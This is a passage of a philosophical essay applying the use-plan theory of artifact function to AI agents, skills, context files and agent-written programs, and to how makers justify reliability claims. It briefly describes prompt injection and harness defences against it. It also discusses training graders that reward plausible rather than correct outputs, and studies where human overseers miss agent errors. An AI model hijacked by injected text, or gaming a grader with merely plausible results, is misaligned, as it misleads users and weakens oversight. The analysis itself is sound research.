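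They also found that longer was worse. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points, and the most comprehensive ones added 0.7.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, got a less encouraging result. They put 31 public web development skills into the prompts of four models, mostly from 2025. The average pass rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and only 17 to 36 per cent of skill-project pairs showed any gain, depending on the model. To find out why, they also tried irrelevant skills of the same length. These did similar damage to Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, so the added length probably distracted those models. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, irrelevant text was nearly harmless, but the relevant skills misled them.

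The losses were most consistent on easy tasks. Each model had two attempts and could often recover from a mistake by trying something slightly different. Yang and Fan suggest that a skill that fixed such details in advance took this freedom away. When they removed parts of each skill in five helpful pairings, the lists of things to avoid were the most reliably useful part. Such lists fit awkwardly into a theory that treats a plan as a series of actions, because a warning isn't an action.

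These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the conditions differed. Yang and Fan put a skill into every prompt, for a kind of work that models know well, whereas Li and colleagues' agents opened a skill when they needed it and often did not already have the knowledge it contained.

Agents don't write good skills for themselves without help. In three of Li and colleagues' combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before solving the task with them, and scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes their content was wrong but confidently worded. *Skill∞* (2026) reports much better results for an automatic method that accepts a revision only if a trial run shows progress on the failure in question. The method reached 60.7 per cent on the same benchmark, more than the human-curated skills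 did. So the problem seems to be more that the instructions were untested than that a machine wrote them.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding agents with and without context files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points. Files written by a language model lowered it by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 on another, and increased the cost by over 20 per cent. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but Gloaguen and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, which makes small effects hard to detect. *Cortex* mentions another experiment in which researchers couldn't separate an average gain of about five points from the variation between runs.

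The files still changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a program that manages Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code. This meets the modest requirement for carrying out a plan, since the agents would have acted differently if the text had been different. Following the instructions didn't help much with the task, however.

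### Manuals that the user reads

Houkes anticipated the objection that his emphasis on communication is misplaced because users don't read manuals and already know what to do with beds, teapots and newspapers. On this view, a designer can succeed only by communicating a plan that users were already going to follow.

He replies that designers have better ways to guide users than manuals, such as commercials that show people using a new feature, or products whose physical form guides behaviour, like a speed bump or a heavy hotel key. He adds that most people do use their toasters as the manual describes. Where designers can only follow their users' habits, he gives the same answer as for the unleaded fuel, that they still have to vouch for the plan and announce any change.

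The objection is much weaker for machines, because the harness puts a context file into the model's input whether or not the model would have chosen to read it. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 mini even searched for the files and reread them several times when it already had the text. A skill can still go unread because the agent has to choose it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill whose author moved the form-filling steps to a separate file, "trusting" that Claude would open it at the right time. Claude may also preview only the first hundred lines or so of a file that it reaches through another linked file, so Anthropic recommends linking every file directly from the main one.

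Bad instructions do no harm in a manual that nobody reads, an advantage that Houkes doesn't discuss. A person who knows how to make toast will also ignore a silly instruction. Models have good habits from their training too, but the experiments suggest that written instructions can override them. Every line also takes up some of the model's attention, even if it tells the model nothing new. Anthropic advises authors to assume that Claude is already very smart and to leave out whatever it knows. Because instructions steer models more easily than they steer people, designers have to be more careful about what they tell models to do.

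### Whether a machine receives testimony

Under condition E of the ICE theory, a user must have received the plan along with testimony that its designer believes in it. The form-filling skill contains something like this testimony. Its author asserts that the first script has a capacity when she writes that it extracts the fields and their locations, and by ordering the steps she implies that following them will produce a completed form. If she believes both claims, she has done her part, whoever reads the file. But if a developer has a model generate a context file and adds it to the project unread, nobody has testified to anything, even if the file matches one that a person wrote with care.

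Receiving testimony is harder to define. If it only requires getting the text and acting on it, then the agents that took up uv qualify. But a person who trusts a leaflet also assumes that somebody vouches for the coffee maker, and she would trust the same words less if a stranger had scribbled them on the box. De Ridder's defence of the lay user relies on that assumption. A machine that responds only to the words, whoever wrote them, does not receive testimony in this sense.

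One could test this by giving an agent identical instructions from different sources. Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment can't settle it, because the text changed whenever its author changed. In some products, some decisions about whom to trust are made outside the model. According to *Harness Engineering*, Gemini CLI checks whether a folder is trusted before loading context files from it. Another agent, Hermes, scans every context file for signs of prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent, and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Blocking a file protects the model but doesn't show how the model would have interpreted it.

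The person who installed the skill is a better candidate for having received the testimony. If she picked it because she trusts its publisher, she has a designer's word that it fills in forms. She probably hasn't read the five steps, so strictly speaking she hasn't received the plan, but she could. Somebody wrote this plan in advance, in plain English, in a file anyone can open, whereas the car's manoeuvres don't exist until it is on the road. If she reads the plan, she meets condition E in the ordinary way, whether or not the agent has beliefs.

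People also need testimony less as they gain experience with an artifact. Houkes observes that someone with a new car trusts it because engineers designed it for transport, while the owner of a five-year-old car relies on having driven it. An agent that begins each session with an empty history can't build up this kind of experience, so it depends on the instructions every time. Developers can give it a memory, and the people who maintain a skill can gather experience on its behalf, but *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on skills so far comes from agents that start with no history and are given the right skill.

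Under the ICE theory, a person who had good reason to believe a false description is not at fault, and this arguably covers the plague doctor. For the agent, it matters a good deal which part is false. If the script in step 3 misses errors, step 5 may catch them, but if the author gave the wrong conditions of use, the agent may open the skill for an unsuitable job and find nothing wrong in any single step. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on large collections of skills in which the choice of skill was a source of failure.

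Whether following the steps will reach the goal can depend on which model reads them. In Yang and Fan's experiment, a skill for optimizing databases raised Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate on one project by 33 points and lowered those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Coder by 22 points each. Across all the pairings, a skill's effect on one model hardly predicted its effect on another. A toaster's manufacturer can take for granted what an adult is able to do, but a skill's author can vouch for her plan only with the models she has tried it on. The Agent Skills format has a field for the intended product, required software and network access, but none for the reader's abilities, which Vachtsevanou and colleagues had included in their signifiers.

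## What function an open-ended agent has

A skill for filling in PDF forms gives an agent a definite job. But people often open an agent without choosing a skill and ask for whatever they need. The woman who had her trip to Lisbon booked may ask the same agent the next day to fix a spreadsheet or write to her landlord. A coffee maker has an obvious function, but it is harder to say what this agent is for, or whether it is for anything in particular.

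The ICE theory ascribes a function relative to a plan. For an open-ended agent, that plan has to be the user's, because no person has communicated or received the agent's own plan.

### The user's plan for an agent

The user's plan is to state a goal, grant the agent access to things like her card and calendar, and check the result. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way. A person supplies the task, answers questions and authorizes any actions that need approval, while the agents split up the task and delegate pieces to one another.

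Miehling and colleagues say a system has "functional agency" if it can generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not qualify, since its response to temperature is fixed, but a self-driving car does. The paper describes this kind of agency as autonomy in means, as opposed to autonomy in ends, which would let a system generate its own goals.

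Suppose φ is the capacity to work out and carry out the steps of a task the user describes. The traveller believes that the agent has this capacity and that her plan gets her to Lisbon partly because of it. She can justify these beliefs from the maker's website and perhaps a month of experience. The website also gave her the plan and the maker's word that it works. All the conditions hold about as well as they do for someone who has read the leaflet for a coffee maker.

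The maker's side is a little weaker, because the people who build an agent rely mostly on test results, whereas an engineer can explain why a heating element heats water. But condition C does not require an explanation of the mechanism. Anderson (2019) points out in *Information Processing Artifacts*, a theory of computers as tools, that billions of people compute with devices they could not explain, and that even the creators of some experimental systems cannot explain the computing capacity they demonstrably use.

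So a general-purpose agent can have a function, which is to carry out tasks its users describe. But this function looks too broad to be informative.

### A function as wide as the user's wishes

The function of carrying out tasks that other people describe would not distinguish an open-ended agent from a secretary or a removal firm. Ferrario (2025) discusses this problem for AI in general in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. If prediction counts as a function, then a program that estimates medical risks, a matchmaking algorithm and military targeting software all belong to one kind. He compares this to classing chairs and tables together as four-legged objects that support other things.

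Breadth alone does not make a function empty, though. A computer is for running programs, which is also very broad, and we can still tell when a computer fails to run one. A claim about function is empty only if no outcome could count against it. Even the claim that an agent is for doing whatever users want is not empty, since it is false of every existing agent. Each one fails at some of the things people ask for.

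The philosopher Jesse Hughes, in *Artifactual Functions*, a set of lecture slides, has a formal way to draw the boundary. For him, any claim that an artifact has a function includes the claim that using it is a means to some end. An action *m* is a means to a goal *g* in a situation *w* if *g* is likely enough to hold after someone does *m*:

*w* ⊨ [*m*]*g* if and only if *l*(*w*, [*m*]*g*) ≥ α

Here *l* is a likelihood between 0 and 1, and α is a threshold between ½ and 1, fixed in advance. Suppose α is 0.8, asking the agent for a flight produces a valid ticket 95% of the time, and asking it to get a refund works 60% of the time. Asking the agent is then a means to a ticket but not to a refund. The agent's function covers only the goals whose likelihood clears the threshold, which may be a very large set but not all goals.

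The boundary also depends on the situation. In Hughes's example, firing the starting pistol starts the race if the pistol is loaded, but not if the runners are also deaf. An action can therefore stop being a means to an end when another fact is added. Asking the agent for a ticket works if it has the traveller's card, but may not work if the airline also blocks automated visitors.

This makes the function bounded but not easy to know. Someone who buys a coffee maker knows which goals it serves before using it, whereas the traveller finds out what the agent can do by making requests. After three good bookings, she may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it can handle a refund. On the ICE theory, justification depends on the person and her evidence, so a cautious user with a year's experience can justifiably ascribe a more definite function to the agent than a new customer can.

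### One agent, countless functions

Aspirin has two functions because people take it under two plans with different goals. By the same reasoning, an agent might have thousands of functions, one for each request, such as booking travel one day and bookkeeping the next.

Houkes and Vermaas already accept something like this for other objects. On the view that ties artifacts purely to plans, a mobile phone with ever more features would be many things at once, and the river Rhine is correctly described as a cooling agent along one stretch and as swimming water along another. They regard this as a curious consequence, not a refutation. But it commits them to *relative identity*, the thesis that two objects can be the same cooling agent without being the same recreational object, and they concede that only a minority of philosophers consider this thesis harmless.

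However, condition E rules out most of the thousands of supposed functions. Suppose, for example, that the traveller works out for herself that the agent can compare her electricity bills. The maker passed on the general plan to her, but nobody passed on a plan for comparing bills, and she has told no one about the plan she worked out. She therefore cannot justifiably ascribe a function to the agent relative to that plan.

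It is also doubtful that each request involves a separate plan. Someone who phones her mother and then phones for a taxi has different goals, but nobody would say that the telephone has a different function for each number in the directory. It is more natural to say that she follows a single plan with a blank for the number. The user's plan for an agent looks similar, since she does the same things whether she wants a flight or a repaired spreadsheet, and only the text and the permissions differ. Using a phone's camera does involve a separate plan, because taking a photograph requires different actions from making a call.

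Houkes and Vermaas do not settle how to count plans. They mention one person who dips a tea bag up and down in a cup and another who leaves it to steep in a pot. The actions seem different enough to make two plans, but it is unclear whether that makes the tea bags different artifacts. Houkes and Vermaas's criteria allow us to treat the agent's plan as one plan with a blank, which seems better because it matches what the maker communicates.

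Narrower functions then arise as people pass on narrower plans. Hughes distinguishes accidental functions, functions by repeated use and designed functions, and illustrates the progression with toilet paper. Someone removes the cardboard core from a roll and pulls the paper from the middle as a cheap substitute for facial tissue. Other people do the same, decorative covers appear, and manufacturers start selling rolls without a core. An agent can acquire functions in the same way. One person has it sort receipts, a few colleagues copy her, and one of them publishes a skill for it. By then the agent is for sorting receipts in much the same sense as a coreless roll is for dispensing from the middle.

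The social standing of use plans keeps a screwdriver from counting as a paint-can opener, but it narrows an agent's function less. Makers of AI systems do state an intended purpose, which has legal consequences, but a maker that advertises help with anything has given that standing to a plan that leaves the task open.

### Whether planning is a physical capacity

The ICE theory requires the capacity to be physicochemical. Heating water is clearly a physicochemical capacity, but working out how to get to Lisbon doesn't seem to be one, and software in general fits this requirement awkwardly. *Computational Artifacts* (Turner, 2018) likewise defines technical artifacts as material objects.

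Anderson offers a way to connect the two, based on the philosopher James Ladyman's notion of an *L-machine*. Let *L* be a logical function that maps inputs *x* to outputs *y*. The function NOR, for example, takes two digits and gives 1 if both are 0, and otherwise 0. A device can compute NOR if it has four distinguishable physical states that stand for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and if its physical behaviour turns the state for 00 into a state that stands for 1 and the other three into a state that stands for 0. In general, if *D* is a physical state and Λ is the physical change that the device undergoes, then

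Λ(*D*ᵢ) = *D*ⱼ whenever *L*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ⱼ

A language model is a much larger case. Its inputs are texts, such as the agent's history so far, and its outputs include requests to use a tool. The hardware passes from a state that represents the history to a state that represents the next piece of text, and repeats this until the request is complete. Described this way, the capacity depends on the materials and structure of chips in a data centre, so it meets the requirement.

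The physical states have to stand for something, but they don't do so by themselves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computationalism, notes that the logical function a circuit computes depends on the threshold above which people count a signal as a 1. More complex circuits admit fewer consistent readings, but the dependence remains. This is not much of a problem for use-plan theory, in which functions already depend on people.

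Another complication is deciding where the machine ends. Anderson's definition seems to exclude machines that take in new information as they run. To include them, he counts the source of the information as part of the machine, provided that the source is finite. This works for a computer's memory. But the travel agent's source includes the airline's website, where other passengers are buying seats at the same time, and it would be odd to count the airline as part of the agent. It is better to say that the agent has the physical capacity to produce suitable requests, and that it needs suitable surroundings for those requests to lead to a ticket, as a car needs roads.

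The requirement is therefore compatible with an agent's function if φ refers to what the agent produces, such as a sequence of requests that reaches the goal. If φ meant forming and keeping an intention, no chip diagram would settle whether the agent had it, and the dispute about machine users would reopen.

A harder question is which object has the capacity, since the definition uses a single variable, *x*, for the harness, the model and the product. The harness may run on the traveller's laptop while the model runs in whichever data centre has room, and the maker can replace the model without changing the product's name.

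### Sorting agents by trustworthiness

Ferrario tries to say when two AI systems are the same and when a system remains the same after a change. He builds on work by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who distinguish artifacts by their function and their *operational principle*, roughly how the parts combine to achieve the purpose. Aeroplanes and rockets both fly, but they work on different principles, so no aeroplane is the same artifact as a rocket.

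Ferrario calls an AI system's function its *techno-function*, which has the form "to predict, recognize or generate *X* using *Y*". Describing this function in increasing detail gives a series of nested kinds. For example, programs that predict a score from financial data form one kind, and those that do so with a particular type of neural network form a narrower one.

He finds no fixed operational principle that all systems with the same techno-function share, because standards for a medical system differ from those for a spam filter and vary from one society to another. He therefore puts trustworthiness in its place. A system has a *trustworthiness profile*, a list of commitments such as keeping accuracy above 90 per cent, and a level τ that measures how well it meets them. In his simplest example, where accuracy is the only commitment, τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9, 0.5 if it is between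 0.7 and 0.9, and 0 below that. Two systems of one kind are then identical at time *t* if and only if they have the same profile and

τ₁(*t*) = τ₂(*t*)

Systems with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.97 both get a level of 1, so they count as identical, while a third with 0.89 is not identical to them. Ferrario accepts the odd results this produces. Two parcel-sorting machines with different neural networks are identical as sorting robots if they meet the same commitments equally well, though he remarks that management finds this argument hard to accept. A company that adds content moderation and a new safety commitment to its assistant for a second country has two systems, regardless of what its chief executive calls them.

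The account helps distinguish agents that have the same broad techno-function. Most general-purpose agents could fall under "generate actions using a request and a set of tools", but their commitments may differ. For example, one may promise to ask before it spends money and another may not. The account also helps identify *x*, since a maker can replace the model without creating a new agent if the profile and level stay the same.

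But it probably separates agents too finely. Users of coding agents set their own limits on access and approval. If those limits belong to the profile, every user who changes a setting has a different system. If they don't, the profile omits much of what makes an agent safe to use. Ferrario's account also differs from use-plan theory on whose intentions count. Ferrario's techno-function is the capability that the designers intended, so colleagues who turn an agent into a receipt sorter would not change its kind, whereas under the ICE theory they can give it a new function.

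### A program that only machines use

After the trip, the traveller asks the agent how much it cost. The agent reads forty receipts into a file, a few of them in pounds from a stopover in London. It writes a short program that converts the pounds to euros and adds everything up. It then sends the program to a second agent and asks it to run the program on the file and return the last line. The second agent does so, and the harness deletes the program. The traveller reads that she spent 1,284 euros.

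The program seems obviously to have been for adding up the receipts, but the ICE theory has trouble ascribing that function to it if only people can hold the beliefs and exchange the testimony. The plan for the program is to run it on the file and read the last line. No person communicated or received that plan, and no person believed that this particular program could add up the receipts, because no person knew that it existed. On that condition, no one can justifiably ascribe a function to the program while it exists.

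If machines can have the relevant beliefs, the use-plan theory fits this case. The first agent constructed a plan and communicated it, which makes it a designer on Vermaas and Houkes's broad definition. The second agent received the plan and carried it out, so it was the user. The message between them served as the instruction leaflet that comes in a product's box. The program ran only once, but the definition doesn't require repeated use. This solution relies on the contested claim that a machine can be a user, and the agents in the planning experiments were weak candidates.

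Denying that the program is an artifact does not avoid the question about function, since the water that cools a power station has a function and nobody made it. Definitions of an artifact also differ. Turner describes artifacts as objects that humans have intentionally produced, which would exclude the program. Houkes and Vermaas say "agent" where Turner says "humans", and they allow that birds' nests and beaver dams are artifacts if animals count as agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2011) goes further and treats as a simple artifact a hook that a New Caledonian crow called Betty made by bending a straight wire, then used to lift a bucket of food out of a pipe.

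The other solution is for the program to inherit a function from the traveller's plan. She asked a question, granted access to her receipts and read the answer. She believed that something in the system would add up the amounts correctly, and that her plan would work partly because of this. Her evidence was the maker's description and the agent's record, and the maker had given her both the plan and testimony. She had no belief about this program in particular, only about whatever did the adding, which turned out to be this program.

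Somebody who doesn't know what a heating element is can have the same sort of belief about the part of a coffee maker that heats the water. A closer example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor and often writes temporary files that nobody opens. It would be strange to deny that these files have a function. But the people who wrote the compiler decided what sort of temporary file it would produce and why, whereas the people who built the agent decided only that it could write programs when these might help.

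The program therefore inherits rather little from the traveller's plan. She could expect something to add up her receipts, but she had no expectation about converting pounds, and perhaps didn't remember that she had bought lunch in London. From her plan alone, one can say only that the program was for helping to answer her question. To say that its function was to convert and add, one has to look at how the answer was produced. Accepting this solution also means adding a rule to the theory, which has none for passing functions from a plan to objects that nobody who held the plan knew about.

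The rule seems worth adding because it keeps the commitment to human beliefs and actions and gives sensible results for programs that don't help. For example, if the first agent had also written a program that contributed nothing to the traveller's answer, such as one to rename the files on her desktop, that program would inherit no function from her request.

Somebody might later find the program in the session log and write a report on how it worked and how to run it. She would then be communicating the plan and testifying to her beliefs, so she would meet condition E. The program would have a function for her and her readers, relative to a plan that they could carry out again. But it would be odd if the program had no function when it ran and acquired one only through a later audit.

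### What the rival theories make of the program

The causal-role theory easily gives the program a function. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* gives the exact definition from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), on which *x* functions as a φ in a system *S*, relative to an analysis of *S*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if *x* can φ in *S* and the analysis adequately explains *S*'s capacity to ψ partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to φ. Let *S* be the two agents with their files, and let ψ be reporting what a trip cost. The program can convert and add, and any adequate explanation of how the system reported 1,284 euros would mention this capacity. So the program's function is to convert and add, and this doesn't depend on any user, plan or belief.

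The traveller's plan could not supply that detail. But the function this analysis assigns depends entirely on which capacity one chooses to analyse. If the data centre warms a nearby swimming pool, the program's function relative to that capacity is to produce heat. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* stresses that such an analysis primarily explains what a system can do now, not why one of its parts is there. The traveller's plan explains why the program was there, so it makes sense to use both. Her plan determines which capacity is worth analysing, and the analysis shows what the program contributed to it.

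Ruth Garrett Millikan's evolutionist theory bases proper functions on a history of selection, which a new program lacks. But Millikan also recognizes *derived* proper functions, which an item gets from whatever produced it. If a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match the skin to the background.

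The receipts program could get its function in the same way. One possible source is the traveller's intention to find out what she spent, which resembles inheritance through her plan. The other is the model's training. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever tendencies led to good outcomes. If writing small programs was one of them, then this program came from a mechanism that exists because its earlier products helped to complete tasks. The program can have a function this way even if no person knows about it and the machine has no beliefs.

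It is debatable whether adjusting a network's numbers is enough like natural selection, since training does not copy a mechanism from parent to offspring. A more serious worry is what the training selected for. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever a grader marks as good. If the grader checked totals against the true amounts, the tendency is there because it produced correct totals. If the grader rewarded totals that looked plausible, the program's derived function is to produce a plausible total, and it would perform that function perfectly even when it misled the traveller. Her intention and the training could then give the same program conflicting functions. Millikan can accept that, because an item may derive functions from more than one source, but the traveller cannot work out from the theory alone which function ought to count for her.

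These verdicts can be compatible. Millikan thinks her proper functions and what she calls "Cummins functions" may both be useful notions in biology, so she could accept that the program has the causal role of adding but deny that this alone makes adding its purpose.

Hughes comes closer to use-plan theory. In the version that Anderson sets out, an *instrumental function* consists of a goal, a use plan, the normal contexts of use and a type of artifact. Ascribing such a function is true only if using an item of that type as the plan prescribes is a means to the goal in those contexts, and some "causally-relevant persons" value this capacity. The second condition is meant to exclude onlookers who could not use the thing to reach the goal.

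Running the program is clearly a means to getting the total. Nobody has to testify, so a program that someone writes for herself and never mentions can have an instrumental function, which the ICE theory denies. The only obstacle for the traveller's program is the reference to persons. She values the total, but she can't value a capacity of a program she has never heard of.

Hughes can avoid this problem because he ascribes functions to types, not single items. Many people value programs that convert currencies and add up receipts, so if the traveller's program belongs to that type, it has the function even though nobody valued this copy. This gives the right answer here, but only because the program is of a familiar kind. If an agent wrote a program of a kind that no person had ever wanted or imagined, it would have no instrumental function on his account, even if another agent used it successfully.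 The traveller's broader plan would still give it one, provided that it helped to answer her question.

Anderson draws a stronger conclusion from the same starting point. He separates a computer's physical capacity to compute from its function of computing, and holds that without agents who use it for their ends there is no computation, only physical change. *From Maps to Metabolism* reaches a similar position through the work of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who hold that a computation's purpose depends entirely on its social use. If the second agent is not a user, then it was the traveller who added up the receipts, using the whole system, even though she was making tea at the time.

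## How a maker can vouch for plans it has not written

Condition C of the ICE theory requires justified beliefs about what the agent can do. The traveller who had her receipts added up can meet it by citing the agent's maker, but the maker has no one else to cite and needs its own evidence.

### Explaining a steam engine

The designer of an ordinary artifact can explain what the object does at each step of its use plan. De Ridder calls this a *technological explanation*, an account of how an artifact's physical make-up enables it to do what people use it for. He borrows the example of the Newcomen steam engine, which drove water pumps, from Peter Kroes.

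A *top-down* explanation begins with the behaviour and breaks it into simpler ones until it is clear which component performs each. A beam that rocks up and down drives the pump, and the steam engine proper moves the beam. A *bottom-up* explanation begins with the parts. The boiler produces steam, a valve lets it into a cylinder, and cold water condenses it there, which leaves a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushes the piston down, which moves the beam.

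A designer who knows that air pressure drives her engine can vouch for more than she has tried. For example, she can tell that the engine will pull more weakly on a high mountain before anyone takes it there. She also knows the plan for running the engine, so she can match each step of the plan to something the engine does. An agent's maker can't do this matching, because when the maker sold the traveller the agent, the plan for her receipts did not exist.

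### Proofs about the planner

The maker of a classical planner can prove from the way the planner searches that every action in a plan it returns is possible when its turn comes, and that the last state satisfies the goal. Logicians call this property *soundness*. The proof covers plans of any length, including plans for goals that nobody has thought of yet.

But engineers wrote the table that lists what each action requires and does. Suppose the office door in the parcel example has a spring that shuts it as soon as the robot turns to something else. The planner still returns "open, pick up, go through", and the proof is still correct, but the robot ends up at a shut door, holding the parcel, every time. If the engineers add the spring to the table, no order of the three actions works, and the planner will correctly find no plan.

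The proof therefore justifies only the belief that the plan reaches the goal if the table is right. This is still very useful, because a few dozen actions can combine into millions of plans. Engineers can check the actions one by one and rely on the proof for the combinations, provided that each action has the same effect wherever it comes in a plan.

Ghallab and colleagues write that predicting what an action will do can be very difficult, and that a table of requirements and effects is often too abstract to be of much use to a system that has to act. In their harbour example, a ship may ask a gate to take its cars, and the gate may agree or refuse. The managing program can't know the answer in advance, so its maker could at most prove that the program has a response to either one. They expect an actor to leave its plan partial when the modelling and information needed to avoid possible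 mistakes would be a greater burden than the mistakes themselves. That is sensible for the actor, but it leaves the maker with no complete plan to prove anything about.

For a language-model agent, nobody has written even a table of what each action does, so there is no record of what happens when it emails a landlord. The maker can still prove some things about the harness, for example that it never runs the payment tool until the user has clicked a button. Such proofs can show that the agent won't do certain things, but the traveller also wants to know that it will get her to Lisbon.

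### What a clean record supports

A maker without a proof can run trials, but these test how well the agent makes and carries out plans, not the specific plan the next customer will get.

Longer plans are less reliable. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the plan, then a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds with a probability of about 37 per cent.

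| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents don't quite fit these assumptions. An agent that gets an error message can try again. Errors also cluster, since an agent that has misread the date of a meeting will book the flight, the hotel and the train for the wrong date. If the overall number of bad steps stays the same, clustering leaves more runs without any. So 37 per cent probably underestimates the success rate of an agent that really is 99 per cent reliable at every step. But a maker that measured the 99 per cent on short tasks can't assume it holds at the ninetieth step of a long one.

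A record without failures supports only a limited claim about reliability. If the true failure rate is *f*, then *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is just under 5 per cent. A maker whose agent has succeeded in all 300 trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but not much more. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars have fewer than one per 100 million miles. Whenever it changed the driving software, it would have to argue that the old miles still counted.

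Combined, the two calculations show that 300 clean steps support a reliability of about 99 per cent per step but only 37 per cent for a plan of 100 steps. To support 99 per cent for the whole plan by the same method, the maker needs 300 clean runs from start to finish, or 30,000 steps.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of how agents do on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon does not measure how long an agent works.

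METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50 per cent horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls off, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

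When *t* equals *h*, this gives one half. Suppose, for simplicity, that β is 1 and *h* is eight hours. The agent then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, but 99 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes. A maker that wants to vouch for its product cares most about the task length at which the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, which METR doesn't report. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

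When METR introduced the 50 per cent horizon in March 2025, it was about an hour for the best models, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

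The trend is more certain than any single estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) January suite were eight hours or longer, so when a model reached about 12 hours, the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The times people take to do the tasks are also uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about these times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

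GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In answer to a reader's question, METR reported that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of one half can therefore combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. A maker that knew which tasks were reliable could vouch for those, but a user who sees only the average can't tell which group her request belongs to. For the same reason, a perfect record over 300 runs of one task may be weak evidence about another task of similar length.

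Agents do less well in records of real work than on METR's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and concludes that METR's benchmark badly overstates what agents can do.

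Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR counts the hours a newcomer to a project, such as a freelancer, would need, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. But he finds gaps of more than thirtyfold, so the unit can't explain all of it. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. A maker can defend a claim about the kind of work it measured, and OpenAI's breakdown is a better basis for that than a single overall number.

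Some work is also hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Such trials show what the models can't yet do, but each one takes an expert's time, so a maker won't run 300 of them.

### Asking the user to approve

Some agents list the steps they intend to take and wait for the user to approve them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, explain that this lets the user verify that the system has understood her and that it will follow the right procedure. She is much better placed to verify the first. A traveller knows whether she meant this Tuesday or the next, but she may not know whether a certain fare allows changes, or whether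 the agent should check the passport rules before it pays. De Ridder defends the lay user by arguing that she can rely on engineers because they know better. A maker that asks her to approve the procedure relies on her instead, though she knows less about it.

In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people worked on writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before judging the draft. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. But participants found it more helpful to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. Evidently, people can misjudge what helps them check a plan.

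*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports more discouraging results from three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Given the usual long list of steps, they missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Assumptions helped in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment but not in this one, perhaps because Ghosh and colleagues made people think about them, while the new display only showed them. More confidence without more accuracy is a bad result for a maker, since its customers will approve bad plans more readily.

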